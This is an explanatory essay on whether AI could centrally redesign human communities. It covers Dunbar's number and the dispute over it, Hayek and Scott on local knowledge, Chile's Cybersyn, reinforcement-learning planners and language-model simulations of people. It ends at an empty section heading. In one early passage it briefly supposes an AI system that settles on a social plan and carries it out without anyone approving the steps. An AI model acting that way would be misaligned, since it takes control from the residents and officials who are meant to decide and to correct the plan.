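# Could AI reorganise human communities, and what are the risks of a centrally designed social order?

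## What it would mean to engineer a community

Social engineering, in the political sense, is a deliberate attempt to change the behaviour, attitudes or grouping of a whole population. (In computer security, the phrase means tricking people out of their passwords.) In 1894 the Dutch industrialist J.C. van Marken wrote that employers needed "social engineers" for their human problems, just as they had engineers for their machines. In the 1920s the Soviet government set out to produce a new kind of citizen. The question now is whether an AI system, or people using one, could redesign how communities are put together and what rules of conduct their members live by.

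Officials ran the earlier projects, and they could read only so many files. They dealt with people by category because they could not deal with them one at a time, and they learned late, if at all, what their orders had done. The question is worth asking now because software that reads ordinary language, works through millions of records and holds a separate conversation with every resident might remove those limits. However, the old failures may have had little to do with a shortage of staff.

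### Structure, norms and designers

A designer could try to change a community's structure or its norms. Structure is who lives with, knows and deals with whom. A housing authority that moves forty families to another estate changes structure, and so does a website that suggests new contacts. A social norm is a rule that people follow because they believe others follow it and expect them to, like waiting one's turn in a queue. Structure and norms affect each other. People may drop a norm after moving away from everyone who would notice them breaking it, and a norm of marrying within one's faith keeps a network closed for generations. Still, a designer who can change one may be unable to change the other.

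It also matters who the designer is. A state or a company may use AI as a tool, in which case officials or managers, whom residents can vote out or sue, choose the aim, and the software does the surveying and calculation. An AI system might instead act by itself, settling on a plan and carrying it out without anyone approving the steps. There may also be no designer, as when a firm sets its software to show people whatever they will click on, and their friendships and habits shift over some years. It is easy to confuse these cases when talking about AI "reorganising society". An app that has changed who talks to whom is evidence that technology can alter a community, but rather weak evidence that anyone could steer the change towards a form chosen in advance.

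A few terms from political theory will recur. Central design means that one body plans a social order and applies the plan to everyone in it. Its opposite is spontaneous order, a pattern such as a language or a market that arises from many people's actions without a plan. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought such orders use knowledge that no planner could collect. Legibility, a term from the political scientist James C. Scott, is how easily an authority can record, count and compare what it governs. High modernism, also Scott's term, is strong confidence that experts can redesign society on scientific lines. Value pluralism, which the philosopher Isaiah Berlin defended, is the view that there are several basic values, which can conflict and do not reduce to one.

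### A city of 6,000 villages

Suppose a city government wants to regroup its 900,000 residents into 6,000 communities of 150, each small enough for everyone in it to know everyone else. The worry behind this hypothetical plan comes from *Dunbar's Function* (2008), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is best known for his warnings about AI. Yudkowsky argues that people fare badly in societies too large for them to know or influence. An employee of a big company works under rules made by people she has never met and cannot realistically talk to, and a citizen of a big country is in the same position with its laws. A member of a hunter-gatherer band could at least argue with the chief. If that failed, she could leave with her more sensible friends and gather food somewhere else. The cost of equipment and existing contacts and contracts now hold people in place. Yudkowsky also argues that someone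 who could have been the best in her band at something now measures herself against the most successful people on Earth, because the media keep showing them to her.

He thinks that human emotional make-up should change slowly, so it makes sense to look at the environment too. He goes little further than that towards a programme. He diagnoses a problem but does not propose that an AI resettle anyone, and he calls the literal figure of 150 "more or less bogus". He even suspects that some of the fear of powerful AI, including well-meaning AI, has the same cause, since such a system would be one more force regulating people's lives from out of reach. This counts against the invented city, where a resident could walk across the yard and argue with the head of her own community, but the body that decided who lives where would be as remote as any ministry.

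*Human Identity and the Evolution of Societies*, by the biologist Moffett (2013), gives a reason to doubt that a society goes wrong simply by passing a certain size. Human societies can grow into the thousands and sometimes to a billion, which no other vertebrate's can, and Moffett attributes this to shared labels that mark people as members. If he is right, humans are equipped to live among strangers. This does little to answer Yudkowsky's complaint about power, because a shared label such as a common language doesn't give people access to those who govern them.

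### Where the figure of 150 comes from

The British evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar got the figure from primate brains. His hypothesis was that an animal has to keep track of its relationships in order to live in a stable group, and that the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, limits how many it can track. Dunbar (1993), in *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans*, took 36 genera of primates and plotted average group size, *N*, against the neocortex ratio, *C*, which is the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. The best-fitting line was

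$$\log_{10} N = 0.093 + 3.389\,\log_{10} C$$

and it accounted for about 76% of the variance. The human ratio is 4.1, which gives a group of 147.8, with 95% limits of 100.2 and 231.1. But 4.1 is about half as large again as the ratio of any other primate, so Dunbar had to extend the line well past his data, a step that statisticians discourage, as he acknowledged. Other measures of brain size gave him anything from 107.6 to 248.6.

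He then searched the ethnographic literature for human groups of about that size. Hunter-gatherers and small-scale farmers lived in layers: camps of 30 to 50 people, clans or villages of 100 to 200, and tribes of 500 to 2,500. In the nine societies with accurate counts, the middle layer averaged 148.4 people. The test was fairly lenient, since he asked only whether some layer fell within the predicted range.

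The makeup of the middle layer matters more for a planner. Its members often lived scattered over a wide area and might come together once a year for a ritual, so they were acquaintances and frequently not neighbours. Dunbar later put the limit on living together much lower. *Managing the stresses of group-living in the transition to village life* (2022) sets it at about 50 for people with no formal means of managing conflict. At that size, on his hunter-gatherer data, homicide accounts for half of all adult deaths. A city that built housing blocks for 150 people because of the primate graph would be mistaking a group of acquaintances for one that lives together.

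### The Hutterite rule

The Hutterites, an Anabaptist people who farm communally in North America, divide a colony when it reaches about 150 people. Dunbar reports that they do this because peer pressure no longer keeps behaviour in order beyond that size, and they would rather split than set up a police force.

In practice, Hutterite colonies divide at a wider range of sizes than the rule suggests. In *Modeling Group Size and Scalar Stress by Logistic Regression*, Alberti (2014) fitted a curve to records of colony sizes at division and just afterwards. One colony had split at 124 people, another at 202. The curve puts the critical threshold at 127 and the greatest likelihood of a split at 158. The size also seems to depend on how the colonies earn their living. Peaceful Societies, a website on communities that avoid violence, reports that colonies traditionally divided at 120 to 150, but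 that the price of farmland has pushed them into manufacturing, which lets them grow larger. One Hutterite told a reporter that colonies can now reach 200, "if peace can be kept".

Internal organisation also affects the limit on group size. Alberti cites the contrast between two South American peoples, the Yanomama, whose villages break up above about 200 people, and the Kayapó, whose villages have nested social segments and reach 600 to 800. This fits the argument in *Dunbar's Number*, by the anthropologists de Ruiter, Weston and Lyon (2011), that brain physiology alone cannot explain how humans form and manage groups.

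In *Optimising human community sizes*, Dunbar and Sosis (2018) find that communities of 50, 150 and 500 are more common and last longer than communities of other sizes, and that a religious ideology helps larger communities hold together for longer than a secular one does. They say they cannot explain why these sizes work better. The Hutterites also share a faith, own everything in common and divide their colonies themselves. A planner who copied only the size of their colonies would leave out these features, which are harder to copy.

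### The dispute over the number

Related species resemble one another because they share ancestors, so 36 genera are not 36 independent pieces of evidence. Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, redid the calculation with larger datasets and methods that account for this. Their Bayesian models gave average human group sizes of 69 to 109, with 95% intervals running from 4 to 520. Their generalised least-squares models gave 16 to 42, with intervals running from 2 to 336. The model they considered the best test of Dunbar's idea gave 69.2, with an interval of 3.8 to 292.0, and they concluded that naming any one number is futile.

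Dunbar replied the same month, in The Conversation's *Dunbar's number*, that they had fitted the wrong kind of line. Least-squares regression assumes that the measurements on the horizontal axis, here brain size, contain no error. When they do contain error, the line comes out too flat, and its predictions are furthest off at the far end of the graph, where humans are. Dunbar had used reduced major axis regression, which allows for error on both axes. He wrote that this method predicts 158, while least squares predicts 71 from the same dataset. *The Social Brain Hypothesis Thirty Years On*, also by Dunbar, adds that primates fall into four bands, each with its own steeper line. The line for apes and humans gives 152.2, with an interval of 100.0 to 227.5.

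The flattening is a real statistical effect and may explain some of the low estimates. But the 152.2 is weaker support than it looks, because the band includes humans, so the human figure helped to fix the line that "predicts" it. Putting the human ratio into Dunbar's separate equation for apes alone gives about 140, which is close to the old figure but rests on only four genera.

Dunbar's objection to the wide intervals seems mistaken. He says his critics reported how far the data scatter around the line when they should have reported how uncertain the line itself is. His own least-squares fit to all the primates predicts a human group size of 82.4, with a range of 25.7 to 245.5 based on the scatter and 56.2 to 121.6 based on the uncertainty of the line. But a single species can fall far from the line, so a prediction for humans needs the wider range. Dunbar also argues against least squares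 on the grounds that the observed human average, about 154, falls outside the narrower range, but it is well within the wider one.

His critics then tried his preferred method on their own data. In *The ideal number of friendships isn’t as few as you think*, Lind and Lindenfors report that it gives 289.8, or 404.1 for monkeys and apes only. The answer evidently depends on the dataset as well as the method.

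Direct counts of people's contacts give Dunbar better evidence than the primate line. His *Structure and function in human and primate social networks* (2020) gives 153.5 for Christmas-card lists, 134.3 for mobile-phone calls in Europe and 250 for e-mail, with an overall average of about 154. But each of these networks is drawn around one person. A woman's 150 contacts may include cousins, colleagues and old schoolfriends who have never met one another, so dividing a city into closed groups could not give every resident her own 150.

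The size of the invented city's communities, and so their number, depends on whose estimate the planners adopt. The last column of the table comes from simple division.

| Source of the estimate | Group size | Communities in a city of 900,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Dunbar, original primate line | 147.8 | about 6,100 |
| Lindenfors and colleagues, preferred model | 69.2 | about 13,000 |
| Lindenfors and colleagues, lowest estimate | 16.4 | about 55,000 |
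| Lind and Lindenfors, using Dunbar's method | 289.8 | about 3,100 |
| Dunbar's limit for living together without formal conflict management | 50 | 18,000 |

At least one institution, the Swedish tax authority, has already used 150 as a design parameter, but the two sides disagree about how. Lindenfors and colleagues say it restructured its offices to stay within 150 people, while Dunbar says it gave each tax officer 150 clients.

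### What a designer would have to do

Suppose the city settled on 150 anyway. Its planners would first have to know enough about the residents to say which groupings might work. A city of 900,000 has about 405 billion possible pairs of people, and the plan would put some 67 million of those pairs in the same group. The planners would have to predict how people would respond, including to the plan itself. Then they would have to change the structure, either by ordering people to move, as states have done, or by leaving them where they live and using an algorithm to change who is in contact with whom. Residents might bring their old expectations into the new groups and not behave as the plan requires, so the planners would also need to change what people believe and expect of one another. Some residents would refuse, and the planners would need a way to get them to comply. Parts of the plan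 would be wrong, and someone would have to notice and correct them while people were living under it.

All of this assumes that someone has decided what the 6,000 communities are for and how to recognise success. If Berlin was right about values, no single goal would suit everyone, and the planners would have to decide how much room to leave for communities that want something else.

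## Whether a central designer can know enough about a community

Planners must first find out enough about the residents, a problem that resembles one economists argued over for decades in what historians call the socialist calculation debate. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises claimed that a socialist state could not run an economy rationally. If the state owned all the machines and raw materials, nobody would buy or sell them, so they would have no prices, and officials could not tell whether a ton of steel would do more good in a bridge or in ploughs. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices itself, raising them for goods in shortage and lowering them for goods in surplus. Friedrich Hayek asked what such a board would have to know. His answer also applies to designing a community, because any such plan depends on facts about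 particular people.

### Hayek's argument

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argues that nobody ever has the data needed to plan a whole economy, because they exist only as scattered, incomplete and often contradictory bits of knowledge in many people's heads. He accepts that if one mind knew everything people wanted and everything available to satisfy them, finding the best use of it all would be a problem of pure logic, which economists had already solved. Their solution requires that the rate at which people would trade one good for another be the same in every use. If a bakery would give up two hours of labour for a sack of coal and a laundry would give up three, for example, both could gain by trading the laundry's labour for the bakery's coal, so the existing arrangement was not the best one.

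Hayek thought that much of the knowledge that matters is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". Experts might still know best if all of it were scientific, but this kind belongs to people like the shipper who makes a living from half-empty steamers, the estate agent who deals almost entirely in temporary opportunities, and anyone who notices that a machine is standing idle. What they know is not a general law, and it may be worthless next week.

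If life went on as expected, a planner would never need to revise a plan. National statistics look fairly steady, and Hayek thought this misled economists into believing that little was changing. In his view, the totals are steady because people keep making small adjustments, such as one supplier stepping in when another fails to deliver. The statistics cannot show these adjustments. Statisticians combine things that differ in location, quality and other details, and a decision may depend on those details. Planners would therefore have to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

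Unlike a central designer, the man on the spot knows his own surroundings, but he knows little else. Hayek's solution was the price system, through which people pass on what they know. When a source of tin dries up, the few who know of the shortage bid up the price, and tens of thousands of others use less tin without knowing why.

Later readers usually add that much local knowledge is tacit, meaning that the people who have it could not fully put it into words. A caretaker may know which tenants will quarrel without being able to explain how he knows. This makes a planner's task harder, because a planner cannot collect such knowledge with a form.

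### Facts that do not exist yet

People who cite Hayek often combine two different claims. The first is that the facts go out of date before planners can collect them, and the second is that some of the facts do not exist until people make choices.

Hayek's 1945 essay mostly supports the claim about collection. In it, he allows that a single mind with all the dispersed information might have reached the same solution as the market, which he calls "just conceptually possible". He argued for the other claim more openly in a 1968 lecture, where he described competition as a procedure for discovering facts that nobody would otherwise know.

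A central designer may be unable to learn what people want by asking them, because people may not know until they face a real choice. A woman asked whether she would rather live near her sister or near her work may have no answer until someone offers her two actual flats at two actual rents. By then, something she did not foresee may also matter. Her choice may depend on where her friends are going, while theirs depends on her. She is not hiding anything from the designer, so a better questionnaire would not help much.

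This claim is stronger for unfamiliar choices than for familiar ones. Someone who has bought the same loaf every Friday for ten years reveals almost nothing new by buying it again, and a shop can safely order the bread in advance. Members of a reorganised community would face many unfamiliar choices, about neighbours and rules that are new to them.

If a central planner knows too little about a community because the information is hard to collect, faster and more detailed collection will reduce the problem. But if the information doesn't exist until people make their choices, the planner can only guess what they would choose or let them choose.

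### Scott's forest

Hayek's planner fails to see local knowledge, while James C. Scott worried about planners who destroy it by rearranging things to make them easier to see. His main illustration, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), is scientific forestry in Prussia and Saxony, which began in the late eighteenth century. The state wanted a steady income from timber, so it needed to know how much timber it had, but the timber in an old mixed forest is hard to measure. Foresters worked out tables for a standard tree, then made the forest resemble the tables by clearing the undergrowth and planting Norway spruce, all of one age, in straight rows. Someone with little training could then estimate the yield.

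The first generation of spruce grew very well, partly because the old forest had built up the soil. The second did much worse, but by then about a century had passed. The undergrowth, dead wood, insects and birds had helped to keep the soil and the trees healthy, but the tables left them out. Foresters later put out nesting boxes and brought in ant colonies to replace what their predecessors had cleared away. Local peasants had also lost grazing, firewood and medicinal plants, which the state had never counted because they brought it no revenue.

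Scott took this as a parable of what can happen when an authority pursues legibility. He distinguished technical knowledge, which an expert can write down completely as rules, from mētis, the practical knowledge that people gain only through long experience of tasks that are never quite the same. A housing register may record that a woman of 58 occupies a two-room flat, but it will not record that she keeps spare keys for half the flats on her staircase or that people bring her their quarrels. If the authority moves her, it breaks an arrangement it didn't know about. Scott found a similar pattern when Tanzania's government moved its rural population into planned villages.

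Scott's forest example is useful but one-sided, and people, unlike trees, can object to how they are managed. In Programmable Mutter's *High Modernism made our world*, the political scientist Henry Farrell praises Scott's criticism of the state but finds his alternative weak. Modern life depends on large bureaucracies and markets, as Scott reluctantly admitted, and neither can work without simplified categories. A vaccination register, for example, also makes people legible. Scott gives good reason to fear an authority that remakes a community to suit its records, but less reason to object to the records themselves.

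### Chile's attempt to plan with a computer

Chile's government tried to overcome these difficulties with computers in Project Cybersyn. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, an engineer at the state development agency, wrote to Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who specialised in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The historian Medina describes in *Project Cybersyn* how President Salvador Allende's socialist government was rapidly taking over industry. By the end of 1971 it had all the major mining firms and 68 other important companies, and it needed a way to manage them.

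Beer had access to one mainframe computer. When its processing delays passed 48 hours, the team moved to a less busy machine. They built the network from telex machines, which are typewriters that send text down a line. The previous government had left 400 of them in storage. The plan had four parts: the telex network, a program to analyse factory data, a simulator of the whole economy, and an operations room where officials would review the results and decide what to do.

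The computer received very little information by present standards. Engineers visited each factory, drew a flow chart of its work and chose about five quantities to track, such as energy or raw materials. Medina notes that one was the share of employees absent that day, which the designers treated as a measure of "social unease", although workers could be absent because they were ill rather than angry. Beer's early reports described control in real time, but each firm sent its numbers once a day, and the team struggled to get managers to do even that. By May 1973 the system included 26.7% of the nationalised firms, a little over a hundred.

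The program checked whether each number was outside an acceptable range or starting a trend. Beer wanted the factory's own manager to get any warning first and have a fixed time to deal with it before his superiors were told. That would have left decisions with Hayek's man on the spot as long as he could handle the problem. According to the statistician Shalizi (2022), in notes also titled *Project Cybersyn*, the staff instead alerted the factory and headquarters at the same time. He also judges that the results came back too late to give early warning, which was the program's purpose. The simulator never got past the experimental stage. The operations room never went into service, and the charts on its screens were slides that graphic designers had drawn by hand.

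The telex network was more useful. In October 1972 a strike by truck owners threatened to bring the country to a standstill, and the government used the telex machines to find out which roads were open and where fuel and materials were running short. The network carried about 2,000 messages a day. One official recalled that it let the government coordinate 200 loyal trucks while 40,000 drivers were on strike. Medina concludes that the network helped the government survive. Shalizi gives it less credit. He points out that the strike ended in a political compromise, with generals joining the cabinet, and that telegrams would have worked as well. He accepts that the network gave Allende more time and a better bargaining position.

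Edwards (2026), in *Networked Information and Industrial Output*, has since tried to measure the effect, using monthly figures for twenty industrial sectors and a model of how badly a trucking stoppage should have hurt each one. Total industrial output fell by roughly 9%. The four sectors the government had prioritised did better than the model predicted, by an average of 17 index points. When he shuffled the priority label among the sectors at random, the gap was as large about one time in ten, so the result could fairly easily be luck. The protection was also concentrated where the state owned the firms, supply chains were simple and the army helped with distribution, so it is difficult to say how much the telex machines contributed. Food and drink, where coordination was most needed, got no measurable protection.

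The strike weakens Hayek's argument somewhat, because a central office did collect knowledge of time and place quickly enough to act on it. After the strike, the government also had a daily report on production and transport with figures only a few days old, whereas earlier statistics had taken six months. But the successful messages were mostly in ordinary language, came from people who could see the blocked road, and owed little to the five indicators. The office was also directing only a small fleet, towards an aim that everyone in the room shared. The military coup of September 1973 ended the full system before it could be shown whether it could guide an economy. Shalizi thinks that a completed Cybersyn would have been a dashboard, useful for warnings but no substitute for a market. It would also have needed honest figures from managers who might have had reasons to distort them, as Chinese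 officials did with harvest figures under Mao.

### What sensors and language models add

Lange gave an early version of the technological reply in an essay published in 1967, two years after his death. He wrote that a computer could now solve the planners' equations in less than a second. This missed Hayek's point, which was about how planners would get the right numbers to put into the equations.

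The argument from AI is better because it addresses how the designer gets information. Phones, payment cards and electricity meters record much of what people do as they do it. A language model can read the full text of every complaint letter, which a clerk in 1972 would have reduced to a code. A chatbot could interview every resident of a city in the same week, follow up on unusual answers and interview them again the next month. Software can keep the details that Hayek's statisticians had to combine into totals before anyone could use the data.

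Some of the best support for this view comes from two of its critics. In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, Farrell and Fourcade (2023) call the use of machine learning to organise social, economic and political life "high-tech modernism". They compare it with the bureaucracies that Scott described and accept that it discards much less information. Netflix, for example, sorts its viewers into more than two thousand "microcommunities", and a viewer's choices can move her between them or might in principle create a new one, which a census office with a dozen categories could not do. They also grant that such systems take in some tacit information, with sometimes eerily accurate and sometimes badly wrong results. In his essay on Scott, Farrell adds that a language model doesn't work by anything like a written rule, so it fits neither Scott's idea of technical knowledge nor his idea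 of mētis. He leaves open whether it can capture what the old rulebooks missed.

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large models with prices, election results and government statistics, all of which compress what many people know into a usable form but lose part of it. Before 2008, for example, central banks watched a few variables that looked stable while trouble built up in the housing market. On their account, a large model reproduces the patterns of its training data on average. It is therefore most accurate about common situations and least accurate about rare or new ones. This is a problem for a central planner because local knowledge consists largely of exceptions, including details about particular people that the model may not have.

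Losing information about a community matters only if the lost details would have changed the decision. Hayek, for example, admired prices precisely because they leave so much out. The objection that a designer loses information is also strongest against a model that answers from its training data alone. A planner would connect the model to current records and use it to interview people, which should reduce the mistakes that come from relying on averages. The model would still miss whatever nobody had recorded or thought to mention.

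Even people who are willing to share what they know leave out details whose importance they don't recognise. In *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, Gogoll (2026) applies Hayek to software companies. In his example, a developer knows that the system keeps a user's data for 72 hours after a deletion request, which she sees as a trade-off between speed and storage. A colleague who knows what the company has promised its customers would see a breach of privacy, but he doesn't know about the 72 hours. Telling staff to report anything of ethical importance doesn't work, because the developer would first have to know that her detail was important. Gogoll argues mainly from theory and earlier field studies, and he writes about firms rather than towns. But a similar gap could arise in a town, since the woman with the keys would probably not describe herself to an interviewer as part of the city's care services.

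AI might help in Gogoll's case. The software's code and the promise to customers are both in writing, so a model given both could detect the conflict. Finding out about the keys would be harder, unless an interviewer happened to ask the right question.

Gogoll also argues that budgets and prices give at least a rough signal that money or tin is scarce, but no such signal combines the ethical details scattered around an organisation. The same seems true of much of community life. There is no market price for a neighbour who settles quarrels, although rents show which districts people want. People left to themselves have to rely on gossip, reputation and moving away, which are slow and often unfair. Hayek had a strong case that prices allocate tin better than a planning board could, but that doesn't show that people in an unplanned neighbourhood use what they know equally well.

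### Which claim AI weakens

AI considerably weakens the claim that planners cannot collect the facts in time. Delay and the volume of facts were a large part of Hayek's case, and both matter much less when software can record events as they happen and read ordinary language. Unspoken knowledge is still a problem, though a smaller one. AI does almost nothing to weaken the claim that some facts do not exist until people choose.

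The city that wants to regroup its 900,000 residents would run into both problems. Its planners would need to know who cares for whom, who cannot manage stairs, who is hiding from a former husband and which families have not spoken since a funeral. If one resident in ten has such a change each year, about 250 files go out of date every day, which software could probably keep up with. A one-byte score for how well each of the 405 billion pairs of residents would get on as neighbours would take up 405 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. But if each resident knows 150 others in the city, only one pair in 6,000 is acquainted, and the rest have no relationship for a sensor to record or an interviewer to ask about.

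A planner could try to predict those relationships from people who seem similar, perhaps by testing the groups on a simulated population. The prediction might be good enough for many purposes, but the planner could check it only by putting the people together.

Software that sorts people into categories they don't know about can also cut off one source of correction. Farrell and Fourcade point out that people who know their category can argue with it, and that officials sometimes adjust the category in response. They contrast redlining in the United States with newer ways of judging borrowers. Redlining, the refusal of credit to whole neighbourhoods, most of them poor and Black, was unjust, but anyone could see it on a map. A lender's model may now use the average battery level of an applicant's phone, and an applicant who does not know this cannot object that her battery is old. The system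 adjusts to what she does next, but she has no chance to explain. A city that sorted its residents this way would have more data about them than any earlier government, but its officials might still miss mistakes that a resident could easily have pointed out.

The planners could show residents the proposed groups, let them try living in one and record who stays. This would produce knowledge that no survey could, and software would make such trials cheaper to run and revise. Residents would then be making many of the decisions themselves. Hayek allowed for something like this when he wrote that others can use a person's local knowledge only if they leave the decision to him or make it with his "active coöperation". A plan that people want to join could therefore draw on much more of what they know than one that moves them against their will.

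## Whether a designer can predict how people will respond

Even planners with complete records would not know what people will do once the rules change. They could find out by trying the rules on residents, but that is slow, and bad rules would hurt them. AI researchers have therefore begun testing rules on simulated people first.

### Training a planner on artificial players

The researchers first record every move people make while playing a game under various rules. They then train neural networks to imitate those players. A social planner, an algorithm that sets the group's rules or payments, plays many games with the imitations and learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to earn more of a set reward. Finally, the researchers test the planner's rule on new people. Other planners have learned to win players' votes or to change who plays with whom, but an experiment with a shared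 resource shows most clearly how well the method predicts.

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) uses a game in which four people who cannot talk to one another share a field of 200 flowers. Each round, a "manager" hands out flowers, and each player chooses how many to keep as money and returns the rest. The number returned grows by 40% and goes back into the field, which holds at most 200. If the manager hands out the whole field, 50 flowers each, the players can refill it by returning about 36 each and keeping 14, and they can repeat this for as long as the game lasts. A player who keeps all 50 earns more that round, but if everyone does so, the field is permanently empty.

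The researchers first wrote some rules by hand. Player *i* receives

$$e_{i,t} = w\,\frac{R_t}{4} + (1-w)\,R_t\,\frac{c_{i,t-1}}{\sum_j c_{j,t-1}}$$

where $R_t$ is the number of flowers in the field, $c_{i,t-1}$ is what the player gave back in the round before, and $w$ sets how far the manager ignores past behaviour. With $w=1$ everyone gets an equal share, free riders included, and the field usually died. Only 5% of groups still had all four players active after 40 rounds. With $w=0$ the shares are proportional to what people gave back. A player who returns nothing once then gets nothing, so he has nothing to return and is out for the rest of the game. At least one player lasted to the end in 60% of those groups, but never all four.

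To train the planner, the team recorded several hundred games under random values of $w$, built the imitations, and set the planner to maximise the total that players kept. They then recruited 640 new people and assigned 40 groups to the planner and 40 to each of three hand-written rules. Groups under the planner kept about 150% more than groups under the proportional rule, the best of the three, and the total was split more equally among players. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything, was just over 0.2 under the planner and just under 0.4 under the proportional rule.

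The planner tended to cut off free riders for one to five rounds and then make a generous offer to bring them back. It also shared more equally when the field was full. Koster and colleagues turned the link between sharing and the size of the field into a rule they could explain, $w=(R/200)^{22}$. Even when the field is 90% full, $w$ is only about 0.1, so most of the flowers still go to those who gave. The shares become nearly equal only when the field is almost full. In a second experiment, this rule earned players about as much as the planner did, with less inequality. In a third, a retrained planner earned them somewhat more, but players clearly preferred the simple rule. They found it fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play under it again. The comparison was a little unfair, because players read how the simple rule worked but learned only that the planner aimed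 to make everyone as much money as possible. But anyone who governs by a rule that nobody can explain will have the same disadvantage.

The imitations predicted the human results closely, even for the simple rule, which was not in their training data. But the simple rule was a limited test, because it only varies $w$ within a range that the training games had already covered. A different type of rule, such as one that lets players talk or expel each other, would have been a harder test. All 4,952 people in the project were from the UK or the USA, and Koster and colleagues say they do not know whether the results hold elsewhere.

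Imitation requires records of people playing the same game. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead tests artificial players that learn from scratch. Five players pick apples in an orchard, but the apples stop growing unless someone leaves to clean a river. Human groups kept the apples growing when players could identify each other and failed when they were anonymous. The artificial groups showed the same difference and, like the humans, took turns cleaning. However, the researchers had built in a penalty for having a worse reputation than the others, and ordinary self-interested learners do not cooperate in such games. The model reproduces the human result, but it could have predicted that result only if someone had already guessed that reputation mattered.

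### Populations made from language models

No town has records of hundreds of reorganisations that could be used to train a model to imitate how people respond. Language models might make up for the missing data, since their training text includes so much of what people have written about themselves and each other.

The best-known attempt to predict people's responses is by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and the researchers instructed a language model to answer questions as each person would. In the first version of the study, the simulations matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers when they retook it two weeks later.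 That version became known for this figure, which *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), a simulation of how Canadians with different skills judge their government's AI strategy, cites in support of the approach.

That scale does not start at zero, though. In a 2026 revision with a newer model, Park and colleagues give the raw figures:

| Way of predicting a person's answers | Share correct |
|---|---|
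| Give everyone the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best simulation in the table reaches 92% of people's own consistency, but predicting the same answer for everyone reaches 75%. Demographic facts barely raise that figure. The interview raises it more, so the method captures more than a stereotype.

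It did not help predict choices about real money. The participants also played five games in which they could share money, trust a stranger or cheat. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations with the most information had an average error of 0.29, compared with 0.28 for assuming that everyone makes the average choice. The simulated people were too inclined to maximise their earnings. Apparently someone can describe her life and values for two hours without revealing how she will treat a stranger when money is at stake, which is much of what a planner of communities would want to know.

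Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got a much weaker result in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their "digital twins". The twins scored 74.8% on a measure of accuracy where random answers score 62.9%. Twins given only 14 demographic facts scored 74.6%. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged about 0.20.

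The teams disagree partly because they measured different things. Peng and colleagues point out that the original interview study correlated answers across questions for each person, while they took one question at a time and checked whether the twins correctly predicted who would give higher answers than whom. A planner choosing which residents could share a kitchen needs the second kind of prediction. Peng and colleagues also often asked new questions, whereas Park and colleagues used an established survey, and their participants had directly stated the answer to about one in ten scored questions in the interviews. Newer models may also explain part of the gap, but Peng and colleagues tried several, including Gemini 3 Pro, and none did much better.

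Some of the errors could lead a planner to underestimate residents' objections. The twins were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than the people they represented, and they found online targeting less intrusive. A city that asked simulated residents whether they would mind an algorithm choosing their neighbours would probably get too favourable an answer. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) lists weaker loss aversion as a known fault, meaning that losing what they have bothers simulated people less than it bothers real people. Planners could therefore underestimate how hard residents will fight to keep their flats.

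### Forecasting groups and experiments

Groups are easier to predict than individuals, because some individual errors cancel out. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), simulated populations got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics.

A planner needs to know what a change will do, and people's opinions under present conditions are only a start. In *Large language models can predict results*, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments with 469 effects. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled guesses of human forecasters. The earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar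 and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85. But GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects. In five experiments by Park and colleagues, even the best-informed simulations typically made effects 4.9 times too large, although they ranked them well. A planner could use such a simulation to choose between two proposals, but not to estimate how much either would achieve.

The strongest evidence so far comes from Vivalt (2026), *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* Vivalt gave models the published plans of trials, nearly all of them randomised, and asked them to predict the results directly instead of simulating the participants. She used only papers that came out after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra's median error over 862 forecasts was 0.053 standard deviations. Most effects in such trials are small, so always predicting no effect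 also works fairly well, but Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, about half the 0.040 from that approach. In an older collection of 635 evaluations, predicting a study's result from earlier studies of the same intervention gave a median error of 0.093. The two samples differ, but the comparison suggests that a planner might do better to consult a model than to assume that what worked in one town will work in the next.

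Predictions seem to be less accurate on subjects close to community design. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments with 78% accuracy, but had particular difficulty with experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

Language models have also failed to reproduce how people respond to community structure. Han, Battu and colleagues (2024), in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*, used them to repeat an experiment in which people stand in a ring and choose each round whether to pay a cost that benefits their neighbours. Humans with fixed neighbours keep cooperating if the ratio of benefit to cost exceeds the number of neighbours, and they cooperate less when the experimenter shuffles partners every round. GPT-4 cooperated more with shuffled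 partners, while GPT-3.5 cooperated about 50% of the time in the fixed networks whatever the payoffs. The team ran each condition only five times, and current models may behave differently from these older ones. But a planner who had trusted the GPT-4 simulation in 2024 would have concluded that stable neighbourhoods make people less cooperative.

### When people know about the policy

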